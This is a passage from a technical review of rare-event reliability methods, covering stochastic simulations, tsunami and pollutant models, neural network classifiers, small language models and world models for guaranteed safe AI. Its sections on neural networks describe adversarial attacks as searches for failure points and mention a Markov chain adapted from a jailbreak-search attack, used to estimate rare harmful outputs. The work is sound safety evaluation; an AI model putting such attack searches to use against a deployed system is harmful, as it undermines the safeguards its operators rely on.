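An iterative solver finds these eigenvalues from products of the operator with chosen noise histories. For each product, it first solves a linear equation forward in time to find how a small change in the noise affects the state. It then solves a second-order adjoint equation backward in time to find the resulting change in the gradient. With automatic differentiation, the user only has to program the simulation, and the product takes one more line of code.

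### Noise that depends on the state

In many systems the strength of the noise depends on the state. In a population model, for example, random births and deaths cause larger fluctuations when there are more animals. The constant σ then becomes a function σ(X), and the product above no longer works in general.

With constant σ, two kicks at different times influence each other only through the system's own dynamics, which smooth the effect twice. When σ depends on the state, an early kick also directly changes the size of later kicks, and this effect is smoothed only once. The eigenvalues then typically shrink only in proportion to 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

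Suppose, for illustration, that μᵢ = 1/(2i). The product of the first 100 factors 1 − μᵢ is 0.056, and the product of the first 10,000 is 0.0056, so there is no point at which one can stop. The Carleman-Fredholm determinant uses different factors:

∏ (1 − μᵢ) exp(μᵢ).

For small μ, each factor is about 1 − μ²/2, and the squares have a finite sum, so the product converges. In the same illustration, it is 0.754 after 100 factors and 0.753 after 10,000. The exponentials change the result, so the full formula includes a separate term to correct for this, computed from the part of the operator whose eigenvalues do have a finite sum.

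Schorlepp and Grafke show why this is needed using geometric Brownian motion, in which a quantity changes by random percentages. They calculate an exponential average instead of a failure probability because its exact value is known. In one case the correct prefactor is 0.414, but the ordinary determinant gives 0.577. The ordinary determinant of the time-stepped system does give the right answer, but only if all the eigenvalues are included, and there are as many eigenvalues as inputs.

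### A predator-prey model and a pollutant

The smaller test uses a predator-prey model with state-dependent noise. The model starts in equilibrium, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the prey concentration reaches 0.5 at time 10. With 4,000 time steps (8,000 inputs), SORM gives 1.85 × 10⁻⁴. Plain Monte Carlo with 520,000 simulations gives a 95% interval of 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.32 × 10⁻⁴. The search took between 41 and 47 iterations, whether the model had 250 time steps or 4,000.

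The agreement shows that thousands of inputs don't by themselves make the method fail, but it is a weak test of the curvature correction, because FORM, which omits that correction, gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ at the same design point, also inside the Monte Carlo interval. Schorlepp and Grafke later ran 900 million simulations at each of three noise strengths, and SORM matched them closely over a wide range of thresholds.

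In the larger, more demanding test, a pollutant enters a two-dimensional flow with four vortices, and a random velocity field occasionally carries it from one vortex to another. Failure means the concentration at a chosen point in another vortex reaches about 0.15 at time 5.

| Grid points × time steps | Prefactor | Equation evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 64² × 512 | 0.490 | 1,763 |
| 128² × 1,024 | 0.508 | 1,808 |
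| 256² × 2,048 | 0.495 | 1,919 |

The finest version has 64 times as many combinations of grid point and time step as the coarsest but needs only 9% more equation evaluations, though each evaluation takes longer on a finer grid. Most of the evaluations, 1,604 in every row, are used to find 200 eigenvalues.

At noise strength ε = 0.1, these numbers give a failure probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. FORM would give 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the prefactor matters here. The SORM estimates agreed with the results of about a million simulations at ε = 0.1 and half a million at ε = 0.05. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 230,000 runs for a 10% error at ε = 0.1, and far more for a rarer event. The computation SORM needs hardly depends on how rare the event is.

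Because the random velocity field is smooth, it can be described with only 512 numbers per time step, compared with about 131,000 if every grid point had its own independent noise. The finest version still has about a million inputs in total.

The search for the design point was harder than the curvature calculation. The optimiser could get stuck when it started from zero noise or a random guess, because almost no pollutant reached the target and the gradient nearly vanished. Schorlepp and Grafke therefore started it from a flow they had designed to push the pollutant in the right direction. This works if the engineer already has a good idea of how the failure happens.

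Their theory assumes a finite time horizon and a unique, non-degenerate design point. Non-degenerate means that every factor 1 − μᵢ is positive, which rules out the sphere and other cases where a symmetry makes a continuous family of failures equally likely. The theory also excludes metastability, in which a system stays near one state for a very long time before jumping to another. Uniqueness is hard to prove, so they suggest repeating the search from several random starting points, which has the same weaknesses as any restart method.

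### Tsunamis

The tsunami model of Tong and colleagues also had only a few curvatures that mattered. An earthquake randomly changes the height of the ocean floor, and the shallow water equations describe how the resulting wave travels to the shore. Failure means that the average wave height near the shore exceeds a threshold. The adjoint method computes the gradient, and the design point is the most likely change in the ocean floor that would cause such a wave.

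This problem has only 20 random inputs, so it is not high-dimensional in the way the pollutant model is, but it does show that the search can work through a complicated nonlinear simulation. Tong and colleagues added artificial viscosity to the equations to prevent shocks, the sudden jumps that steep waves can form. This also helps to justify the adjoint derivatives. They list the one-dimensional ocean and the assumption of a unique design point among the limitations.

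### Counting curved directions

Flat surfaces can be easy to handle even with many inputs. In *First Excursion Probabilities for Linear Systems by Very Efficient Importance Sampling*, Au and Beck consider linear structures under random shaking. Each response at each instant is a linear function of the noise, so the boundary where it reaches its limit is flat. The design point on that boundary follows directly from the structure's response to a single impulse, without any search. Ten seconds of shaking in steps of 0.01 seconds gives 1,000 inputs and at least 1,000 such boundaries, all of them known.

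For curved surfaces, Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, derived the first explicit error bound for second-order formulas that accounts for the number of inputs. Let d = n − 1 be the number of sideways directions. For normal inputs, the relative error is at most a constant times

(φ₂² + φ₃² + φ₄) d²/β² + 1/β²,

where φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄ measure the size of the surface's second, third and fourth derivatives after scaling all lengths by β. Since φ₂ is β times the largest curvature κ, its part of the bound is simply (κd)². If all curvatures are equal, this is the square of their sum. For the parabolic surfaces above, it is about 1 when κ = 0.001 and about 100 when κ = 0.01, and Breitung's formula is in fact 29% too high in one case and useless in the other.

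They also prove that the d²/β² growth can occur, so no better bound holds for all surfaces. But the bound applies the largest curvature to every direction, so it is far too pessimistic when the surface curves in only a few. For the surface with κ = 1 in one direction and 998 irrelevant inputs, the bound is about a million, although Breitung's formula is only 5% too high. Removing the irrelevant inputs first leaves d = 1 and a bound of ordinary size.

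Curvature at the design point can also miss the problem. In one of their examples, the surface has no curvature there at all and bends away only with the fourth power of the sideways distance. SORM then makes no correction to FORM, but the true probability differs from the leading formula by a fraction of about

(d² + 2d + 24)/(24β²).

At β = 5, this is 24% with ten sideways directions. With 100 it is 1,700%, so the approximation no longer holds.

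Sampling can still work where SORM has lost its accuracy. Wang and colleagues built a sampling proposal from the design point and the curvatures there. The proposal's error bound contains the same derivative terms as SORM's, and the largest is usually the third derivative times d/β. SORM is accurate only when these terms are close to zero, but sampling can work when they are moderate, because more draws then reduce the error. The bound grows only as a mild polynomial in the number of inputs.

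Whether design-point methods work therefore depends mainly on the number of directions in which the limit-state surface curves strongly, and on whether the weak curvature in the other directions adds up. The number of inputs matters much less. For the soil slope with 200 inputs, the surface was almost flat and FORM was accurate. For the steel frame with 500 inputs, the surface curved strongly in only three directions, but that was enough to make the FORM estimate inaccurate.

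Many real systems seem to have few important directions. Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, note that many simulators depend mainly on a few combinations of their inputs, and use these combinations to reduce the computation needed for adaptive sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) found that the failure surface of a standard test problem, a nonlinear oscillator with six inputs, is almost flat, so the problem's effective dimension is one.

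Before trusting the result, an engineer can calculate the leading eigenvalues of the curvature matrix A to find the strongly curved directions, then check whether the remaining small curvatures add up. For a random vector ξ of standard normal numbers, ξ·Aξ equals the sum of all the curvatures on average. For the surface with κ = 0.01 in 999 directions, every eigenvalue is small, but a single random vector gives a sum of about 10. If curvatures of opposite sign might cancel, the engineer can use the squared length of Aξ, which on average equals the sum of the squared curvatures.

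## What has been found on neural networks and language models?

Neural networks suit these methods in that automatic differentiation gives the gradient of any output using only about as much computation as a few runs of the network. For more than a decade, researchers have also looked for failures in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough that the network misclassifies it. Under normally distributed noise, the smallest such alteration is the design point.

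### Adversarial examples as design points

A classifier calculates a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Take an image z₀ and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, so that z = z₀ + σu. A natural limit-state function is the margin

G(u) = logit of the original class − highest logit of any other class,

which reaches zero when the noise changes the prediction. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use this margin with the opposite sign. The alteration σu has length σ‖u‖, so the shortest alteration that changes the prediction is σu*, and β is its length divided by σ.

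Suppose the shortest adversarial perturbation of a handwritten digit has length 1.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the noise has σ = 0.3. Then β = 1.5/0.3 = 5, and FORM gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a typical noise vector has length 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The noise is 5.6 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, yet it almost never changes the prediction.

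Tit and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Franceschi and colleagues that describes this gap. For inputs of dimension d, the ratio of the size of an adversarial perturbation to that of random noise that causes an error is of order 1/√d. For a flat boundary, this is because noise that causes errors with probability Φ(−β) has a typical length of √d/β times the distance to the boundary. For β = 3, or an error rate of 0.00135, this gives the following lengths.

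| Data set | Inputs | Noise length ÷ adversarial length |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 18 |
| ImageNet (photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 129 |

An adversarial example is poor evidence of how often random perturbations of similar size cause errors. If a network has 784 inputs and a flat boundary, a random perturbation twice as long as the adversarial one crosses the boundary with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines a "directional perturbation risk" to relate adversarial examples to random perturbations of the same magnitude.

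The match with the design point also depends on the noise distribution and on how the attack measures distance. Many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel instead of the total length of the change. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, a change of ε/2 becomes u = 0.67 in standard normal space, a change of 0.99ε becomes 2.58, and a change of exactly ε becomes infinite. An attack that changes every pixel by ε is therefore infinitely far from the origin in standard normal space.

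### What an attack leaves out

As Tit and colleagues point out, an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. If it finds one, the result doesn't show whether the example is isolated or part of a large set. The attack doesn't take the distribution of the noise into account, so it gives no probability. It finds the distance to the failure region but not the region's volume, which also depends on the curvature of the boundary.

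SORM is meant to add the curvature that FORM leaves out, but it cannot do so for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) if the curvature is computed by automatic differentiation. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so G is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. SORM then gives exactly the FORM result, even if the boundary bends through thousands of kinks, whereas point fitting would capture this bending.

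Attacks also tend to stop at a point slightly farther away than the closest one. Say the boundary is flat with β = 5 and the attack ends on it at a distance of 5.5. FORM then gives a failure probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, which is 15 times too low.

### From an attack to a probability

Importance sampling can correct that error. In the 2024 paper *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon use an adversarial attack to find a vulnerable region and guide the sampler towards it. The attack serves the same purpose as HLRF in structural engineering. They compared the method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, and report accurate failure probabilities for various models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

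They also acknowledge that the method relies on an effective attack and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. If the attack finds a point at distance 5.5 on the flat boundary at β = 5, that point is 2.3 to the side of the design point. Centring the proposal there raises the number of runs needed for a 5% error from 2,270 to about 509,000, compared with 1.4 billion for plain Monte Carlo. The increase occurs because a sideways shift c multiplies the second moment by exp(‖c‖²).

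The same factor may partly explain the trouble with ImageNet. If the centre is off by 0.01 in every coordinate, the second moment rises by 8% with 784 inputs, by 36% with 3,072, and by a factor of 3.4 million with 150,528. An attack doesn't need that much precision, because it only has to change the prediction.

A classifier can also fail in several ways. It can mistake a digit for any of nine others, and an attack that accepts any wrong class finds only one of these boundaries. If all nine boundaries are flat, equally far away at β = 5 and at right angles to one another, sampling from a proposal centred on one of them will typically give about a ninth of the failure probability. The obvious remedy would be to run a separate attack for each class and sample from a mixture of the resulting proposals, though one class can also have several failure regions.

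The French technology company Thales released *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), software that offers plain Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling for neural networks under noise. FORM and importance sampling need a search for the most probable failure point, and adversarial attacks are one of the available search methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), Tit stresses that traditional reliability methods are hard to apply to the high-dimensional data of deep learning.

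### Sampling without a design point

Other researchers had already estimated such probabilities without looking for a design point. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used multilevel splitting, which is closely related to subset simulation. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. On MNIST, 250 Markov chain steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Where failures were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate, the comparison was a plain Monte Carlo run with five billion samples. CIFAR-10 needed more steps. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a test of whether the failure probability is below a critical level, and applied it to large networks.

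Both methods treat the network as a black box. The 2023 sampler of Tit and colleagues adds the gradient. It replaces the sharp line between safe and failing inputs with a gradual penalty:

Z(τ) = E[exp(−τ max(G(u), 0))].

At τ = 0 the average Z is 1. As τ grows, safe inputs count for less, and in the limit only failures count and Z equals p. The sampler raises τ in steps, estimates the ratio of Z between neighbouring steps, and multiplies the ratios. For a flat surface at β = 3, Z is 0.082 at τ = 1, 0.017 at τ = 2, 0.0043 at τ = 4 and 0.00135 in the limit, so none of the ratios is smaller than 0.08. At each step the sampler discards inputs with a large penalty, replaces them with copies of others, and moves all the inputs with a Markov chain that uses the gradient to propose better moves.

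Tit and colleagues tested the sampler on a linear function with known failure probabilities, using 200 repetitions and counting each gradient as two runs. At p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient improved accuracy with few runs but not with more. At p = 10⁻¹², the gradient-based versions were clearly more accurate at every number of runs tested. The test is more a check of the sampler than a reason to prefer it, since HLRF solves a linear problem exactly in one step.

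Unlike the attack-driven method, the sampler doesn't depend on a single well-placed centre. But it follows low values of G, so Breitung's objection to subset simulation also applies to it.

### Exact dominating points of small networks

For a small enough ReLU network, an analyst can find the design point with certainty. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* showed in 2020 how to write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let x be the input of a ReLU, known to lie between L < 0 and U > 0, and let y be its output. One variable z, which must be 0 or 1, describes the unit exactly:

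y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − L(1 − z), y ≤ Uz.

These inequalities give y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. The other operations of a standard image classifier, including convolution and pooling, can be written the same way. The solver minimises ‖u‖² subject to all these constraints and G ≤ 0. When it finishes, it has proved that no failing input is closer than the one it found, which neither HLRF nor an attack can do.

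The two-region system from earlier, which fails at u₁ ≥ 3 and u₁ ≤ −3.2, is a network with a single ReLU:

G = 3 − u₁ − max(−2u₁ − 0.2, 0).

Failure requires u₁ ≥ 3 if the unit is off (z = 0) and u₁ ≤ −3.2 if it is on (z = 1). The solver compares the two cases and returns u₁ = 3. The analyst then adds the constraint u₁ < 3, which removes the region covered by the first dominating point, and the solver returns u₁ = −3.2. After one more constraint no failing input is left, so the list of dominating points is complete. Importance sampling with a mixture centred at these points has the efficiency guarantee described earlier. The 2020 paper proves this for any piecewise linear model with normal inputs, provided every output threshold can be exceeded.

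Large networks are difficult because each ReLU doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, even though the number of variables and constraints grows only in proportion to the number of units. Webb and colleagues' network has 512 ReLUs and therefore about 10¹⁵⁴ patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns without examining them, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The number of dominating points can also be a problem, as it was in Deep-PrAE's traffic-sign test.

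The 2020 paper's first test was much smaller, using a random forest (a model that averages decision trees) with two inputs and three trees of about 600 nodes each. As failure became rarer, the method's relative error rose from about 2.5 to 5, while that of uniform sampling rose from 5 to 40. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, so the proof that no region is missing is the more valuable result. The proof applies only to the trained model, so if the network stands in for a simulator or a physical system, the real system may have other failures.

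### Why text has no design point

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models in the experiments below have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. There are no intermediate values between two tokens, so the input cannot move gradually towards failure.

One could map tokens to standard normal space by giving each one an interval of u with the right probability. G would be constant within each interval, so HLRF would have no gradient to follow. Reordering the vocabulary would also change β, the distance to the nearest failure, without changing the failure probability. The input space of a language model therefore has no meaningful design point, and the methods researchers use there are related to design-point methods but are not FORM or SORM.

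### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask how often a model gives a chosen target token its highest logit when the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as strings of Python tokens. Later work has adopted this problem. They study rare outputs because a deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common.

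The experiments used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. For each model and distribution, 4.3 billion random inputs were run to get reference values, and 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were then picked. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo would produce even a token of probability 10⁻⁵ only 0.66 times on average.

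Two of their methods are importance sampling over tokens. The simpler one raises the probability of tokens that, according to the gradient, push up the target's logit:

q(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(score/T),

where T controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. For normal inputs, multiplying φ(u) by exp(a·u) moves its centre to a, so this is the discrete counterpart of the shifted proposal. It treats each position in the text separately. The other method scores the whole input at once and explores it with a Markov chain, whose moves Wu and Hilton adapted from an attack that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training.

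Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition, comes closest to using a design point. It works on the model's final activations, 512 numbers from which the last layer calculates the logits. Wu and Hilton transform these to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and find the shortest vector that makes the model output the target. If the activations were normal, this vector would be the design point. It would also be unique, because the last layer is linear, so the activations that produce the target form a convex region.

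FORM would now return Φ(−β), but Wu and Hilton use only the direction of the vector. They split each of n sampled activations into a part along that direction and a remainder, much as line sampling does, and then combine every part along the direction with every remainder. With 65,536 samples, this gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that produces the target. Recombining the parts this way is valid if they are independent. They would be independent if the activations were jointly normal, but in real activations they are only uncorrelated.

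Wu and Hilton found that both kinds of importance sampling beat the decomposition, which beat a simple normal fit to the logits. Token-by-token sampling did better on the smaller models, and the Markov chain did better on the larger ones. They remain interested in methods like the decomposition because importance sampling has to find failing inputs, which may be infeasible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

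### Splitting in activation space

Two years later, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same models, distributions and range of probabilities. It found that both token-based samplers often return zero for the rarest targets, because the search never finds an input that produces them. The decomposition avoids zeros but tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets.

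Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, which is −G in the notation used here. The method starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them, moves the copies with a Markov chain, and repeats these steps until the target has the highest logit. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. With 900 chain steps per round, that is about 40 million evaluations of the last layer and none of the full model.

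The chain needs a formula for the density of the activations. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. In tuning runs, the typical loss was about five times higher with a normal distribution. The chain uses the gradient of this density, not of G, so the gradient keeps the activations realistic while the rising thresholds push them towards failure.

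### Rankings that depend on the cost of underestimation

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss for comparing methods that sometimes return zero. The loss stays finite for zero estimates, and its parameter α controls how heavily it penalizes underestimation. The next table shows the loss for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, leaving out the small correction that keeps the loss finite at zero.

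| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | 100 |

Setting α = 2 gives the loss that Wu and Hilton used. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

With equal costs (α = 1.5), their method had the lowest overall loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. The two-layer results were uneven, as four of the eight distributions show.

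| Inputs to the two-layer model | Token-by-token sampling | Markov chain over tokens | Decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 1,141 | 137 | 66 | 273 |
| Capitalised Python tokens | 726 | 948 | 93 | 28 |
| Python tokens ending with a colon | 556 | 361 | 48 | 13 |
| Python tokens starting with "if" | 147 | 270 | 48 | 7 |

None of these estimates is precise. The best loss in the table is 7, which corresponds to an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 30, although a few very bad tokens can dominate such an average. Splitting did badly on hexadecimal characters because the fitted density had the wrong tails and the method severely underestimated the probabilities of some targets. Structural engineers also risk getting the tails wrong when they choose a distribution for a load.

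At α = 2 the ranking reverses, and the decomposition beats splitting because its errors are mostly overestimates. This would favour the decomposition for safety claims, where underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. But its tendency to overestimate has been observed only in small models and has not been proven, whereas Deep-PrAE gives a proven upper bound.

The table also contradicts Wu and Hilton's finding that importance sampling beats the decomposition. Two changes by Parulekar and Liu may explain the difference. They scored the raw estimates, whereas Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities, which reduced the penalty for estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a programming error in the search for the shortest vector, which improved the decomposition. As in structural reliability, the result depended on how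 well the search found the closest failure.

Even the reference values are uncertain, since those at a probability of 10⁻⁹ rest on about four observed cases and have a standard error of 48%. An activation found by splitting also may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certification, and note that nobody has tested the method on models of modern size, on natural prompts or on outputs longer than one token.

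Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 study of longer outputs by Angell and colleagues, who estimate how often a model gives a harmful response when it answers the same prompt many times. They alter the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the responses to match their probabilities under the original model. This is importance sampling with the altered model as the proposal density, and it took far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo.

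## What must a world model provide before these methods can be used for AI safety?

Text has no design point, but many AI systems act in environments where forces, positions and sensor errors vary continuously. To apply FORM or importance sampling to such systems, an engineer needs a world model, which predicts how the environment changes as the system acts in it.

World models are central to guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches dating from 2024 that aims to produce AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

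If the world model includes chance, it is usually impossible to prove that a violation will never happen, because most systems will fail under some unlikely conditions. The guarantee would instead be an upper bound on the failure probability p, for instance at most one violation in a million hours of operation. FORM and SORM estimate p without an error bound, so they cannot serve as the verifier. Engineers could still use them to find the most likely way for the system to violate the specification, and use importance sampling to estimate how often violations happen, but only if the world model meets several requirements.

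### Twenty small pushes

Suppose an AI system moves a robot arm along a planned path, and x is the arm's deviation from the path in centimetres. It starts at zero, and each of 20 time steps adds a random push:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5uₜ,

where the uₜ are independent standard normal inputs. The arm hits an obstacle if x is 8 or more at the end, so

G(u) = 8 − 0.5(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₀).

The limit-state surface is flat, so FORM gives the exact failure probability. The gradient has length 0.5√20 = 2.24, so β = 8/2.24 = 3.58 and p = Φ(−3.58) = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The design point is uₜ = 0.8 at every step.

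This point describes a failure that an engineer can check. The arm receives 20 moderate pushes in the same direction. None of them is unusual, since 21% of all draws exceed 0.8. Fewer, harder pushes would also cause a collision, but they are much less likely.

| Number of pushes | Size of each | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |

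The engineer can replay the 20 pushes in the simulator to confirm that x reaches 8, and then look for something that might push the arm the same way every time, such as a miscalibrated sensor. The pushes in real failures are less regular. In the average failing run they have a mean of 0.86 and vary around it almost as much as usual.

If the specification forbids x ≥ 8 at any step, not just at the end, the design point stays the same, but the true failure probability is about a third higher because some runs cross the limit and come back.

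### Explicit noise with a known density

All the randomness in the world model must enter through inputs with a known density, so that a run is deterministic once the engineer has fixed those inputs. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) state this assumption in *RADIUM*, a method for finding and repairing robot failures. They move all randomness in the environment into a list of parameters, so the physics and the simulated camera images are deterministic given those parameters.

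If a simulator also draws hidden random numbers, the same u gives a different G each time. The limit-state surface then has no fixed position, and finite differences mostly measure the hidden noise. Treating those random numbers as inputs too solves both problems.

Some learned world models satisfy the formal part of this requirement automatically. A diffusion model, for example, generates its output by removing noise step by step from a standard normal sample, so its inputs are already in standard normal space. But these inputs have no physical meaning, so an engineer could not tell how the failure happens from u itself, only from the run that the model generates from it.

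The harder part is getting the density right. The next table changes one assumption about the pushes at a time.

| Assumption about the pushes | β | p |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard normal | 3.58 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Standard deviation 10% larger | 3.25 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean of 0.2 instead of 0 | 2.68 | 0.0037 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between any two steps | 2.10 | 0.018 |

A correlation of 0.1 between steps is hard to notice in any one pair, but it makes failure about 100 times more likely. FORM can handle correlated inputs, but only if the engineer knows about the correlation. The design point here is a failure made of 20 pushes in the same direction, which suggests that the engineer should measure persistent errors.

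### A failure margin instead of pass or fail

Safety specifications are usually yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a robot arm hit an obstacle. A limit-state function that takes only two values has zero gradient almost everywhere, so HLRF cannot take its first step.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses such a step function to show how misleading its derivative can be. Adding random noise to the input gives the average outcome a smooth, nonzero slope. But an estimate of this slope from the derivatives of individual runs is always exactly zero, and because every run gives the same derivative, the estimate appears to have no error.

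Replacing the step with a steep ramp does not help much. A ramp of width 0.01 has a slope of 100, but a standard normal draw lands on it with probability at most 0.4%, so in a small sample the slope will often be zero at every point.

Design-point methods need a failure margin, a continuous score of how far a run is from violating the specification. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, provides such a score, called robustness. "Always" becomes the minimum score over time and "eventually" the maximum. "And" becomes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

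*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) uses robustness to look for failures in several simulated vehicles. One specification requires a car to stay below 120 miles per hour for the first 20 seconds. The margin is the minimum of 120 − v(t) over that time, so a run that peaks at 112 has a margin of 8 and one that peaks at 123 has a margin of −3.

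Conditional specifications are less straightforward. Another one requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below 35 miles per hour for the first four. The margin is

max(peak engine speed − 3,000, 35 − peak car speed).

A run that peaks at 3,200 revolutions per minute and 40 miles per hour is safe because the condition does not apply, and its margin is 200 revolutions per minute. A run that peaks at 2,900 revolutions per minute and 34 miles per hour is also safe, with a margin of 1 mile per hour. Comparing these margins is meaningless because their units differ. As in Breitung's example, rescaling one of them can direct a search towards a different part of the failure region.

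A margin can also be continuous but flat. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of masses launched at a wall and scored each run by the energy of the contact. For five of 60 launch speeds, the chain did not reach the wall in time, and the gradient was exactly zero. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) lists zero gradients in the absence of contact as one of two fundamental obstacles to using simulator gradients, along with wrong gradients at contacts.

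Distance is a better margin for collisions because it changes even when the bodies aren't touching. It should become negative when they overlap, for example by measuring the depth of the overlap, since a distance that stops at zero is constant throughout the failure region.

### Gradients over many steps

In the robot-arm example, every push has the same effect on the final deviation. Now suppose that the deviation also grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step:

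xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + 0.5uₜ.

The first push passes through 19 more steps, which multiply it by 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200. The derivative of the final x with respect to u₁ is therefore about 1,100, compared with 0.5 for the last push.

A large gradient is not an error in itself. This system is linear, so HLRF still finds the design point in one step. The final deviation has a standard deviation of about 1,490, and FORM correctly gives a failure probability of about one half for the arm.

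Problems arise when x is bounded, as it is in most real systems. If x must stay between −10 and 10, a slope of 1,100 can last for at most 20/1,100 = 0.018 standard deviations of u₁ before x levels off or turns back. The tangent is accurate only over this distance, but HLRF uses it to jump much farther. If G is 8 at the origin and the gradient there has length 1,490, HLRF places the failure surface at a distance of 0.005, regardless of where the surface actually is.

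Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace the problem to the matrices that describe how each step's state depends on the previous one. The gradient contains a product of these matrices, which grows exponentially if their eigenvalues are typically above 1. When they plotted a simulated walking robot's performance against the parameters of its control program, or policy, the curve was smooth for a few simulation steps but very rugged for many. The variance of the gradient across random seeds grew exponentially with the number of steps.

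Averaging over random seeds made the curve much smoother. For such averages, Metz and colleagues found that a slope estimated from function values alone can be more accurate than one computed from derivatives. Suh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for stiff or discontinuous contact and combined the two kinds of estimate.

*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) finds that controlling the variance is often more important in practice than detecting discontinuities.

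These results carry over only partly to design-point methods. Training a policy requires estimating the gradient of an average over runs, and a few extreme runs can ruin that estimate. HLRF follows the gradient of one deterministic run at a time, so ruggedness affects it directly but variance between runs does not. Averaging is also a less suitable remedy for HLRF, because smoothing G changes the limit-state surface and therefore β.

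Shu and colleagues measured how reliable a gradient remains over a long run. They calculated the same gradient for the chain of masses in ordinary and in higher numerical precision, then measured the cosine of the angle between the two results. The cosine was above 0.99 at 40 steps but fell to 0.79 at 80 steps and 0.48 at 320. Up to 80 steps, the score itself differed between the two precisions by only about two parts in ten thousand. A simulator can therefore calculate G accurately but get the direction of its gradient wrong. Repeating the calculation in higher precision reveals the problem, but the gradient's length looked normal.

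Another source of error is that the adjoint method assumes the simulator solves its equations exactly at each step, but fast simulators often stop after a few iterations. For a very stiff chain and one to ten iterations, the adjoint gradient was almost perpendicular to the true gradient of the program that ran.

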